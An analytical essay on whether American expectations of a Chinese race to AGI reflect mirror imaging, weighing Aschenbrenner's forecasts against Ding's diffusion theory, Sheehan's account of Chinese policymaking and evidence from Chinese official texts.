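# Mirror imaging in American views of China's AI ambitions

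## Mirror imaging and Aschenbrenner's forecast that China will race

Many American officials, technology executives and commentators expect China to race the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual tasks (definitions vary). Critics, several of them specialists on Chinese technology policy, reply that these Americans think AGI is close and would try hard to get it first, and so assume that China's leaders think the same way and will act on it.

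Intelligence analysts call this mistake mirror imaging, which means filling gaps in one's knowledge of a rival by assuming that the rival shares one's own beliefs, goals or ways of deciding. A widely used account is Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), based on articles he wrote for colleagues at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) between 1978 and 1986. His examples are analysts who forecast what a Russian spy or the head of India's government will do by asking what they themselves would do in that position.

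### Why analysts fall into it

An analyst can judge whether an army division is ready for combat by working through an agreed checklist, and the answer is as good as the data. There is no checklist for judging another country's intentions, so the analyst has to rely on a model of how things normally happen there, usually without noticing. An analyst who knows little about the country will tend to borrow that model from home.

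More reporting doesn't reliably correct mirror imaging. Heuer describes an experiment in which eight experienced horse-race handicappers ranked the runners in 40 past races, first with five facts about each horse and then with 10, 20 and 40. Their average accuracy stayed flat while their confidence rose at every step. Information about which facts matter and how they connect does help. The experiment suggests that a better count of China's chips and data centers could make an analyst more confident in a theory about Chinese aims without testing it.

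Heuer also gives a case from 1977, when American agencies saw what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they thought South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. Their reasoning reflected an American view of South African interests. Heuer still accepts mirror imaging when an analyst has no insight into the other side and nothing else to go on, but he advises putting little confidence in the result.

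### India in 1998, the Soviet Union in 1976

On May 11, 1998, India began a series of nuclear tests that US intelligence had failed to predict. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had taken office weeks earlier. Its manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", as Best (1998) told Congress in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*. The director of central intelligence asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong.

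Jeremiah told a news conference that spies and policymakers had both expected the BJP to behave like Western politicians, who quietly drop their platform promises once in office (transcript posted by the Federation of American Scientists, FAS 1998). They also could not see why any government would give up economic advantages for a test it didn't need. Jeremiah called this the "everybody thinks like us" mindset, but it was only part of the failure. India had also hidden its preparations well, perhaps helped by what it learned when Washington protested against an earlier round in 1995, and Indian leaders had told American officials that nothing hasty was coming. Asked how much of the surprise was American failure and how much was Indian secrecy, Jeremiah said "about equal". The blind spot extended beyond government. Best quotes a scholar who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that spring that the BJP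 was unlikely to antagonize the United States by going openly nuclear.

In 1976, hard-liners on a presidential advisory board thought the CIA's estimates of Soviet nuclear forces were too complacent, and the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, see the same secret data and write a rival report. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), whose editors side with the panel, reprints long excerpts. Team B called mirror imaging "perhaps the single gravest cause" of American misunderstanding of Soviet aims. It argued that Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as useful only for deterrence, and that the CIA's estimators assumed Soviet leaders agreed. Team B thought Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that mirror imaging had therefore led the CIA to understate the threat.

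The charge turned out to be largely wrong. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published a Pentagon contractor's study based on interviews with former Soviet officers and weapons officials. The interviewees recalled a 1968 Defense Ministry study that found no way for Moscow to win a nuclear war, even by striking first. One general recalled seeing Leonid Brezhnev tremble when asked to push a button at a 1972 exercise, and check that it really was an exercise. On whether a nuclear war could be won, the most important point, Soviet leaders did think much as Americans did. Team B was closer to the truth in saying that Moscow wanted superiority in long-range missiles, though the interviewees attributed this to fear that the United States meant to stay ahead. A Senate Intelligence Committee review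 found that the Team B panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion, but agreed that the official estimates needed improvement.

So someone who alleges mirror imaging still has to show that the rival is different. In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff reviewed the whole record and found that mirror imaging had inflated some estimates and shrunk others. American estimators expected a large Soviet fleet of tanker aircraft to refuel long-range bombers, because American planners would have spent money on one, but the Soviet Union never built it. They also regarded Europe as "peripheral" to the real nuclear contest. In 1960 they estimated that the Soviet Union needed 250 medium-range missile launchers, but with NATO nearby, it built 709.

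### What an American might project onto China

The general charge is too blunt to test against evidence. An American who expects China to race could be projecting any of these:

- a belief, that AGI is near;
- a goal, to dominate other countries by getting there first;
- a way of deciding, in which one state directs one project, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

A government might believe AGI is a few years off without seeking supremacy. It might want AGI mainly for factories and hospitals, or mainly want to stop it from upsetting its own rule. A government might also want supremacy but leave the work to rival companies and provinces with their own plans. Evidence about beliefs, goals and decision-making therefore has to be sorted separately, since a company founder's comments about AGI are evidence of what that founder believes and say very little about what the state has decided.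 The older cases differ in the same way. The South African misjudgment was about a goal, the Indian one was largely about how politicians decide, and the dispute over the Soviet Union began with beliefs about whether anyone could win a nuclear war.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the most widely read cases that China will race in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published on June 4, 2024. All his claims about China assume that his forecast for AI is right. He forecast AGI by about 2027, after which AI systems would take over AI research and build better AI systems, which would do the same in turn (recursive self-improvement, or an "intelligence explosion"). This would produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field.

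Aschenbrenner begins with military power. He argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers could push weapons research through decades of progress in a few years, and he uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what such a gap does in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, had dug in, and roughly matched or outnumbered the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, with guided munitions, early stealth, and better sensors and tank sights. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

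Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison doesn't by itself cover China, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent too. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming warhead. AI strategists call a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, a decisive strategic advantage. The argument is weakest on the step from inventing weapons to fielding them, since the 1991 coalition had years to manufacture its equipment and train with it. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would solve robotics and so speed up manufacturing as well, and that the first superintelligent systems might cripple an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone built new weapons. He grants that nobody knows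 the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow these developments.

Aschenbrenner next argued that China can compete, which many people doubted in 2024. He wrote that it could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". On chips, he noted that Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometer processors, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and that Huawei's version seemed only two to three times worse in performance per dollar. He argued that higher chip-making costs would matter less than they appear to, because fabrication is a small part of the price of an Nvidia chip and chips are only 50 to 60% of the cost of a data center. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit, with the largest training cluster needing perhaps 100 gigawatts. China has the advantage there, because over the previous decade it had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has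 in total.

Aschenbrenner expected Western companies to be so far ahead on algorithms within a few years that their lead would be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he thought their security was so poor that Chinese spies could easily steal the key ideas. He rejected the objection that stolen recipes are useless without hands-on experience, arguing that Chinese engineers already had experience with large training runs and that the missing ideas could be explained in an hour's phone call. Worse, he thought, spies could copy a finished model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which are all anyone needs to run the model. If the model could do AI research, China could use it to start its own intelligence explosion, and could overtake the United States by being less careful.

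The size of the American lead also matters for safety. Aschenbrenner expects serious trouble in keeping superhuman systems under control, and thinks developers may have to stop for, say, six months during the intelligence explosion to solve the problem. A country could use part of a two-year lead for such a pause, but would not dare to stop if it were only two months ahead. In his account, once the United States had clearly won, it would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits if Beijing accepted rules against the spread of dangerous systems.

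Aschenbrenner argues that agreeing on those rules first would not work because "breakout" would be too easy. The arms-control treaties of the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by secretly building more. But if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a government could win by cheating, and each government knows that the other knows this. This part of the argument depends on the premise that a few months are enough. If the advantage took many years to build up, other countries would have time to notice a violation and respond.

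### "If and when the CCP wakes up to AGI"

Aschenbrenner forecast that China would race, but he did not claim that it was already racing. He wrote that American companies had made a much bigger bet on AI than any Chinese effort, and he made his forecast conditional: "If and when the CCP wakes up to AGI, we should expect extraordinary efforts" (the CCP being the Chinese Communist Party). He thought this awakening was likely. He expected the Party to take notice as AI started to automate software engineering, revenues soared and companies planned trillion-dollar clusters, for the same reason that he expected Washington to: "Much as I expect these leaps to wake up the USG".

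This sentence invites the charge of mirror imaging because Aschenbrenner infers Beijing's reaction from the one he expects in Washington, without drawing on any Chinese document, official or budget. The metaphor of waking up also implies that Chinese leaders will come to see something that was already true, leaving only the timing uncertain. A Chinese leader who had studied the same advances and concluded that AI was an important industrial technology, but well short of a war-winning one, would count as still asleep.

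Aschenbrenner's forecast that the Party will wake up to AGI contains all three projections. The Party comes to believe that AGI is near, grasps "what being behind on AGI would mean for their national power", and mobilizes as a single body. He compares this to Google's turn toward chatbots after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but Google is a company with one chief executive. His case against treaties ties belief to goal even more closely. He argues that if both governments are "AGI-pilled" (slang for believing that AGI is likely within years and acting on it) enough to take the dangers seriously, they will also see that predominance is at stake. His argument does not allow for a government that believes in AGI and is mostly frightened of it.

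Aschenbrenner has a good defense, though. His forecast doesn't require Chinese leaders to share American values or temperament, only that they not want to live at another power's mercy, and great powers with every kind of politics have felt that way. If superintelligence does what he says, democrats and Leninists alike would find falling behind intolerable. Soviet missile history gives this some support. Garthoff writes that throughout the mid-1960s, American estimators assumed Moscow would be content with a few hundred intercontinental missiles, enough for deterrence. In 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 by the middle of 1970, but the count that year was 1,371. Yet the United States, whose own main concern was deterrence, had already opted for more than a thousand. The estimators would have come closer if they had asked what their own country did in that position.

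But an incentive affects only people who recognize it. The Americans who failed to predict the Indian tests also reasoned from incentives. They were about right on the economic ones but misjudged how much the BJP cared about them. The defense therefore supports the claim about what Chinese leaders want much better than the claim about what they believe. If they think superintelligence is near and decisive, it is reasonable to expect that they will want it, but American reactions are weak evidence of whether the particular people in Beijing think so.

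Aschenbrenner partly concedes this. "Perhaps the Chinese government will be incompetent", he writes, or perhaps it will decide that AI threatens the Party and stifle it with regulation, "But I wouldn't count on it." Elsewhere he admits that he does not know the Party's intentions. His forecast can therefore be read as a planning assumption, adopted because wrongly expecting China not to race would be catastrophic. That is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty and comes close to Heuer's rule about low confidence, but the essay sounds much more certain than the rule allows.

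Planning assumptions can themselves do harm. Two months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, Kannegieter (2024) warned in *AI Timelines and National Security* that leaders who think a contest is existential and will end within a few years can justify almost anything to win it. Kannegieter recalled the domino theory's effect on American policy in Vietnam and Latin America. The paper's technical case against AGI by 2027 relied on the claim that language models cannot reason, which later progress has made outdated, but the warning doesn't depend on that claim.

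### How the race framing spread in Washington

Aschenbrenner argued in detail for the race framing, which describes US and Chinese AI development as a contest to reach AGI first, with a lasting prize for the winner, but the framing predates him. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from 2026, dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The article cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials that same year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

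In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for far more military spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Afterwards, Transformer reports, the belief took hold among officials that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and that whoever got it first would dominate for good. These ideas closely match Aschenbrenner's premises. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China.

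The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the same case in its November 2024 annual report. It recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to race to AGI. Altman had attributed such a project to China seven years earlier.

Many of the people who spread the framing stood to gain from it. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Opponents of a California AI safety bill warned that it would let China take the lead. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund based on his thesis, and it reportedly grew past $1.5 billion. Transformer has ties to the debate too. Its main funder also paid for some of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy,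 and its article draws on a forthcoming paper in which the article's author and colleagues argue against the race narrative. These interests are a good reason to check what people say about China, but they are not evidence about what China is doing.

The Trump administration kept the word "race" but changed what winning meant. Its 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI, but several administration officials did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. For David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", which is a contest over exports and customers.

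## Why Ding and Sheehan think Washington misreads China

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, mainly disputes Washington's assumptions about what countries stand to win in AI and how soon. He thinks AI will shift power between countries slowly, as organizations of every kind learn to use it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mainly disputes how Americans picture China as a competitor. He thinks they imagine that Xi Jinping personally steers AI there and overlook what the Chinese state rewards.

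Either argument could be right without the other, though people often treat them as one. If Ding is right, a government that staked everything on reaching AGI first would be making a mistake, and Beijing could make it as easily as Washington. Sheehan's claim is that Beijing has not made that bet, whether or not it is a good one. The label "mirror imaging" therefore fits Sheehan's argument much better than Ding's. Ding does not use the term or mention Aschenbrenner in his 2026 attack on Anthropic's view of China, and neither does Sheehan in his long 2025 interview with the Center for Humane Technology.

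### Ding's theory of slow diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding examines how new technology changed which country led the world economy in three past industrial revolutions. He focuses on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into use across an economy or a military, while most theories focus on who made the breakthrough. He argues that general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, mattered most and took decades to have their full effect. The country that adopted them most widely could grow faster than its rivals for a long time, and eventually turned that growth into military and political power.

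A general-purpose technology keeps improving and has uses almost everywhere, but it brings large benefits only when other things change around it. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Allan Dafoe (2021) give the example of factories. Owners who only replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after owners reorganized their plants so that each machine ran on its own motor. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s but did not have their full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s.

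Armies and navies took about as long to make use of electricity. It changed war mostly through communications, and also through searchlights, gun aiming and factory output. Many people had expected wonder weapons, and one magazine predicted in 1911 that waves of electricity would consume everything in their path for hundreds of miles. B. A. Fiske, a naval officer who helped lead the electrification of the American military, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to work it fully into operations, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Radar relied on a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz discovered in 1888, but it became important only in the Second World War.

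Russia gained little from being the first to use electronic warfare in combat, when its forces jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages, so the Germans learned the Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Ding and Dafoe blame Russia's weak civilian electrical industry, which had too few skilled people and bought critical parts from abroad. To check that Russia wasn't behind in everything, they also look at submarines, which required a much narrower set of skills. The Russian navy came much closer to Britain's in submarines.

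Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one case can't prove a general rule, and they cite some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have an impact sooner. If AI followed electricity's timetable, starting from the deep-learning advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. British radio intelligence broke German ciphers in the First World War, and they quote one assessment that it was the most important single factor in defeating the U-boats. That was long before electrification was complete, which helps the other side's case by showing that a single application can matter a great deal before most of a military has adopted the technology.

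Ding (2023) limited the theory's scope himself, telling the Senate Intelligence Committee that his analysis mainly concerns economic competition and has "less bearing on other channels" through which AI could affect national security. A crippling cyberattack by a superintelligent system, one of Aschenbrenner's scenarios, would be one such channel.

### China's "diffusion deficit"

Ding argues that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, a gap he calls a "diffusion deficit". In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), he cites the Soviet Union from 1950 to 1970 as a precedent. The Soviets launched the first satellite, came to spend a larger share of national output on research than any other country, and produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. But a comparison of countries across nine areas of technology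 ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering innovations and worst at getting them adopted. Americans who looked at its inventions expected it to be a technological giant, but by the 1970s its productivity growth was slowing.

Ding points out that Chinese businesses have been slow to take up industrial software, smart sensors and robots. On an international index of access to and use of information technology, China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. He also counted the universities that could train ordinary AI engineers, setting a low bar of at least one researcher with at least one paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–21 China had 29 and the United States had 159. In 2026 he added that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, despite cloud giants such as Alibaba. ChinaTalk's *The Political Economy of China's Cloud* attributes much of this gap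 to low spending on information technology, and notes that cloud services work well only for firms with structured data and standard procedures. Firms probably need much the same data and procedures before they can hand work over to AI.

Some of this evidence is dated. The university count predates ChatGPT, and Selina Xu, a technology analyst who appeared in the 2025 interview with Sheehan, described a huge pool of Chinese AI engineers competing for a shrinking number of jobs. Xu also thought China had been installing industrial robots faster than the rest of the world. That can be true while many Chinese firms still have none, and Ding accepts that China has spread some technologies very fast, including high-speed rail and mobile payments. His figures are good evidence that adoption across the whole economy is slower than in the United States, but weaker evidence about the sectors that Beijing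 cares about most.

The military is one of those sectors. China's strategy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to bring civilian technology into its armed forces, and many Americans assume it works better than anything the Pentagon has. In a forthcoming paper, Ding measures how efficiently each country's military and civilian sectors share technologies, facilities and people, and finds China well behind. Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul, by contrast, describe rapid integration in CSET's *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025). According to an article in War on the Rocks, the Communist Party brought the military to Unitree, a maker of civilian robots, without a direct order, a classified contract or the company's consent. Ding's measure could easily miss informal links like these. Both accounts could also be right, if China is behind but catching up quickly.

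### The exchange with Anthropic

On May 14, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own view of the competition in *2028*. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, when the company expects transformative AI, which it calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". In one, Washington tightens its export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment and stops Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones. American models end up 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington does neither, and China stays only a few months behind.

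Anthropic argues that the time to choose is limited because leads compound. More computing power allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and AI systems increasingly do this research themselves. Anthropic also expects armed forces to benefit quickly. It writes that when a new model becomes good at finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls the model can field it "in weeks, not years".

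Anthropic differs somewhat from Aschenbrenner. It thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it treats domestic adoption as a separate front where China could make up for weaker models. It agrees with Ding that adoption matters but takes the opposite view of which country is good at it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument because it competes with Chinese labs.

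About two weeks later, Ding replied in his ChinAI newsletter with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which compared the company's certainty to religious dogma. He wrote that he had been hearing since 2017 that AGI was two years away, and that Anthropic's own date had slipped from 2026–27 to 2028 in under a year and a half. He countered Anthropic's phrase "weeks, not years" with the example of electricity, which changed militaries over decades. He also checked Anthropic's source for the phrase and found a discussion of Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding thinks people have exaggerated how much AI contributes to drones. He added that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the long-run drawbacks of export controls, such as pushing China to build its own high-end chips, matter much more.

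Ukraine is a weak precedent for Anthropic's claim, because an army fighting for survival will change its habits faster than a peacetime bureaucracy. Anthropic's better example is from April 2026, when it gave selected partners access to a model called Mythos Preview. It reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. An attacker looking for the same bugs wouldn't have to redesign a factory or retrain a fleet. Ding replies that many of Mozilla's systems were fairly well protected, and that AI may help defenders as much as attackers. He may be right about who gains from the model, but that doesn't answer the point about speed.

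### Whether AI could break the pattern

The main objection to Ding is that earlier technologies couldn't improve themselves. If AI recursively improves itself and helps organizations put new systems to use, the long delays of the past may not recur. Ding concedes that AI could be different for this reason, but a reader complained in a comment on his post that, apart from one sentence, he had dismissed the possibility.

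Ding answers that AI creates organizational work for people. He cites OpenAI's account of "harness engineering", an experiment in which three engineers set out to build a software product without writing any of the code by hand. Their main job became designing the environments in which AI agents worked, specifying the agents' incentives and building feedback loops to monitor them. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". Ding argues that spreading such changes across a whole economy or military will take far longer, though the experiment also shows that a small team willing to reorganize itself could make them.

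Figures from the leading labs in late 2026 show the same mixture. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. At Google DeepMind, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. But in an interview published in late November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

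People still do much of the work, as Ding says. But OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, which makes an adjustment lasting decades look implausible for AI research itself. Recursive self-improvement needs only a few labs to reorganize, and they are unusually eager to do it. Ding's reply therefore gives little reason to expect AI's capabilities to grow slowly, but a much better reason to expect armies, hospitals and ministries to fall behind them. How much this lag matters depends on the kind of advantage a government wants. It must wait for diffusion to get AI-run factories or a retrained officer corps, but it might not have to wait to use AI for hacking.

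### Who makes Chinese AI policy

Ding's argument is about technology in general, and most of it would hold no matter who governed China. Sheehan's argument starts with Chinese regulations. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he describes his method as reverse engineering. He breaks a finished rule into its terms, concepts and requirements, then traces each back through officials, scholars, journalists and companies to its source.

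Sheehan's best-known example concerns deepfakes, which the Party came to see as a threat between 2017 and 2019. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, had a lot of money in games, entertainment and other products that use generative AI, and it disliked the way the discussion was going. It began publishing reports on the benefits of the technology, which it gave the more innocuous name "deep synthesis". Officials picked up the term and used it in the title of the regulation that China finalized in November 2022.

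Reporters, academics and companies have influenced the rules too. Reporters and academics documented the dangerous conditions of food-delivery workers, and regulators added protections for workers scheduled by algorithms. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed making companies guarantee that all the data used to train generative AI, and everything the models produced, was true and accurate. Scholars published objections, and Baidu and others lobbied quietly. Singer and Sheehan (2025) report in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the final version in July adopted many of the experts' suggestions.

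Sheehan therefore says the biggest American misconception is that Xi personally dictates China's AI policies and the path of its AI companies. He says Xi is extremely powerful, but most decisions involve details that neither Xi nor other senior officials deal with. He describes senior leaders as the "ultimate backstop", who can stop something if they know about it and oppose it.

These cases are good evidence about regulation but weaker evidence about how China would decide on a national AGI project, which no leader would leave to a regulator and a few companies. Party leaders can also act forcefully when they care about an issue. Singer and Sheehan recount how, between 2020 and 2022, the authorities halted the stock-market listing of the financial company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and devastated the private tutoring industry. By September 2026 Sheehan was describing AI as "far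 and away the technology they care the most about". The more attention senior leaders pay to AI, the less outsiders can infer from the history of the deepfake rules about what those leaders will do.

### AI+ and the argument from scarce chips

Sheehan's evidence about what the state wants comes mostly from AI+ (AI Plus), China's national policy of putting AI to work in manufacturing, science, health care, government and other sectors. Xu noted that the plan does not mention AGI. The policy matters partly because the Party sets national goals and reviews officials in each province and city on how well they meet them. Tristan Harris, who hosted the 2025 interview, recalled Sheehan comparing the Party to a big human-resources department. Sheehan said the message to local officials under AI+ is that any AI company they subsidize should have an application that makes sense in their area. A mayor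 hoping for promotion therefore has more reason to help a hospital or factory use AI than to fund research on superintelligence.

Sheehan combines this with China's shortage of chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output in 2026 will provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Sheehan supposes that China has five million leading chips, which is probably more than it really has. If its leaders wanted one giant AGI project like the Manhattan Project, they would probably not tell officials all over the country to use AI in health care and manufacturing, because those uses would compete for the same chips. But they did tell officials to do this, and they did not order everyone to pool their computing power for DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose founder does believe in AGI.

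This is good evidence that China wasn't running a crash program in 2025, but its strength depends on whether the two uses compete for the same chips. Sheehan grants that much depends on how many chips an AGI project would need. Many applications may run well enough on older chips that are of little use for training the best models. Some Chinese training also happens abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which doesn't reduce the supply inside China. The argument is weaker still as a forecast. Aschenbrenner predicted an extraordinary Chinese effort only after the Party recognized the importance of AGI, so he could accept everything Sheehan says about 2025 and still expect that effort later.

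Sheehan also does not rule out that "somewhere deep in a bunker in Western China" the state is slowly and secretly accumulating chips for an enormous data center, and he hopes American intelligence agencies would find out in time. Xu was more confident, arguing that neither the agencies nor Nvidia could miss smuggling on that scale. India's success in hiding its preparations for the 1998 nuclear tests is a reason for caution, although India didn't have to buy huge numbers of chips from a foreign supplier.

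### Judging AI without AGI as the assumed destination

By September 2026 it had become harder to say with confidence that China was not AGI-pilled, the journalist Derek Thompson reported in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026). Sheehan told Thompson that people in the two countries interpret news differently. Americans have always used AGI as the "anchor", he said, so they take every safety incident and every big math problem solved as a clue to whether AGI is close, while China "evaluates new pieces of evidence without the conclusion in mind". He said that Americans worried about safety had long been drawn to their conclusion and China's political leaders had not, but he did not say those Americans were wrong. He also doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, so he partly agrees with Ding about what the winner would gain.

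This argument is the closest Ding and Sheehan come to a charge of mirror imaging, because it is about what Chinese leaders believe. It is one specialist's judgment, and it applies to political leaders more than to companies. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people think. Sheehan's view also doesn't imply that the leaders will stay unconvinced. People who haven't settled on a conclusion can be persuaded by stronger evidence, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner expected to happen in Beijing. But even if the leaders came to believe that AGI was near, they might still want it mainly for the economy and the Party's control at home.

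## What Chinese leaders and AI companies say and do about AGI

### Do leaders think AGI is near and decisive?

The official Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean either "general" or "general-purpose" artificial intelligence. Researchers use it for a machine that can match people at almost any intellectual task. But it also fits a much more ordinary product, such as a chatbot that can draft letters and write code, as opposed to a program that only recognizes faces. When officials promise to develop it, a translator has to decide which meaning they intend, and a reader who sees only "AGI" in English won't know that the Chinese term is ambiguous.

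Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, thinks Beijing has long meant the stronger version. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) traces the goal to the 2017 national AI plan, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, used the disputed phrase in "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". But Johnson also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not go as far as naming AGI, which is hard to reconcile with that quotation. Government spending in those years suggests the weaker meaning. In an early 2025 ChinaTalk debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary skeptic about a Chinese race to AGI, the skeptic notes that officials in those years favored facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation, and that a much-hyped AI "megaproject" spent only $300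 million, on dozens of small research projects.

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. According to ChinaTalk, China's top leaders had never used the term before. Party newspapers usually publish articles explaining such announcements, and a couple of months later an op-ed in *People's Daily* cited the meeting and distinguished specialized AI from general-purpose AI, which it described as systems that can do multiple tasks and are still in their "early stages". The industry ministry then included the term in a funding call alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects aimed to build data centers with 1,024 processors, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Whatever individual Politburo members had in mind, the bureaucracy doesn't seem to have interpreted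 the statement as an order to build superhuman AI.

Xi Jinping chaired a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model had impressed the world. In Johnson's translation, Xi urged colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", which sounds a lot like Aschenbrenner. The Chinese (占领先机、赢得优势) is closer to "seize the initiative and gain the advantage", and no word in it means "decisive". Johnson calls the session a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable goal, but the words he quotes would suit almost any technology in which Xi wanted China to lead. The choice of lecturer is more interesting, because Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the session, does take AGI seriously. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, reports that Zheng thinks AGI requires a machine not only to process data but also to sense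 its surroundings, act, and adjust to both objects and people. The leaders therefore had access to such ideas, whether or not they adopted them.

Johnson's reading of the 2025 AI+ plan has a similar problem. He writes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", although the plan never mentions AGI. He bases this on the plan's emphasis on AI agents and scientific foundation models, and on its milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. If "applied AGI" includes every large model put to use, then China is certainly pursuing AGI, but so is any government that promotes their use. Johnson is more persuasive when he argues that the Party sees frontier research and widespread use as supporting each other. If so, enthusiasm for hospital and factory applications doesn't show that leaders are indifferent to AGI. He also shows that some state money has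 gone to AGI in a stronger sense. In 2020, Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new institute to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans.

The weaker translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng* became much harder to defend in March 2026. In China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030, planners call on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" and, separately, to promote general-purpose large models. Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, points out that the planners treat these as different things. They would hardly have needed both items if the term just meant a versatile language model. But Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "Explore" is a mild verb in a plan full of targets, and AGI does not appear in the executive summary.

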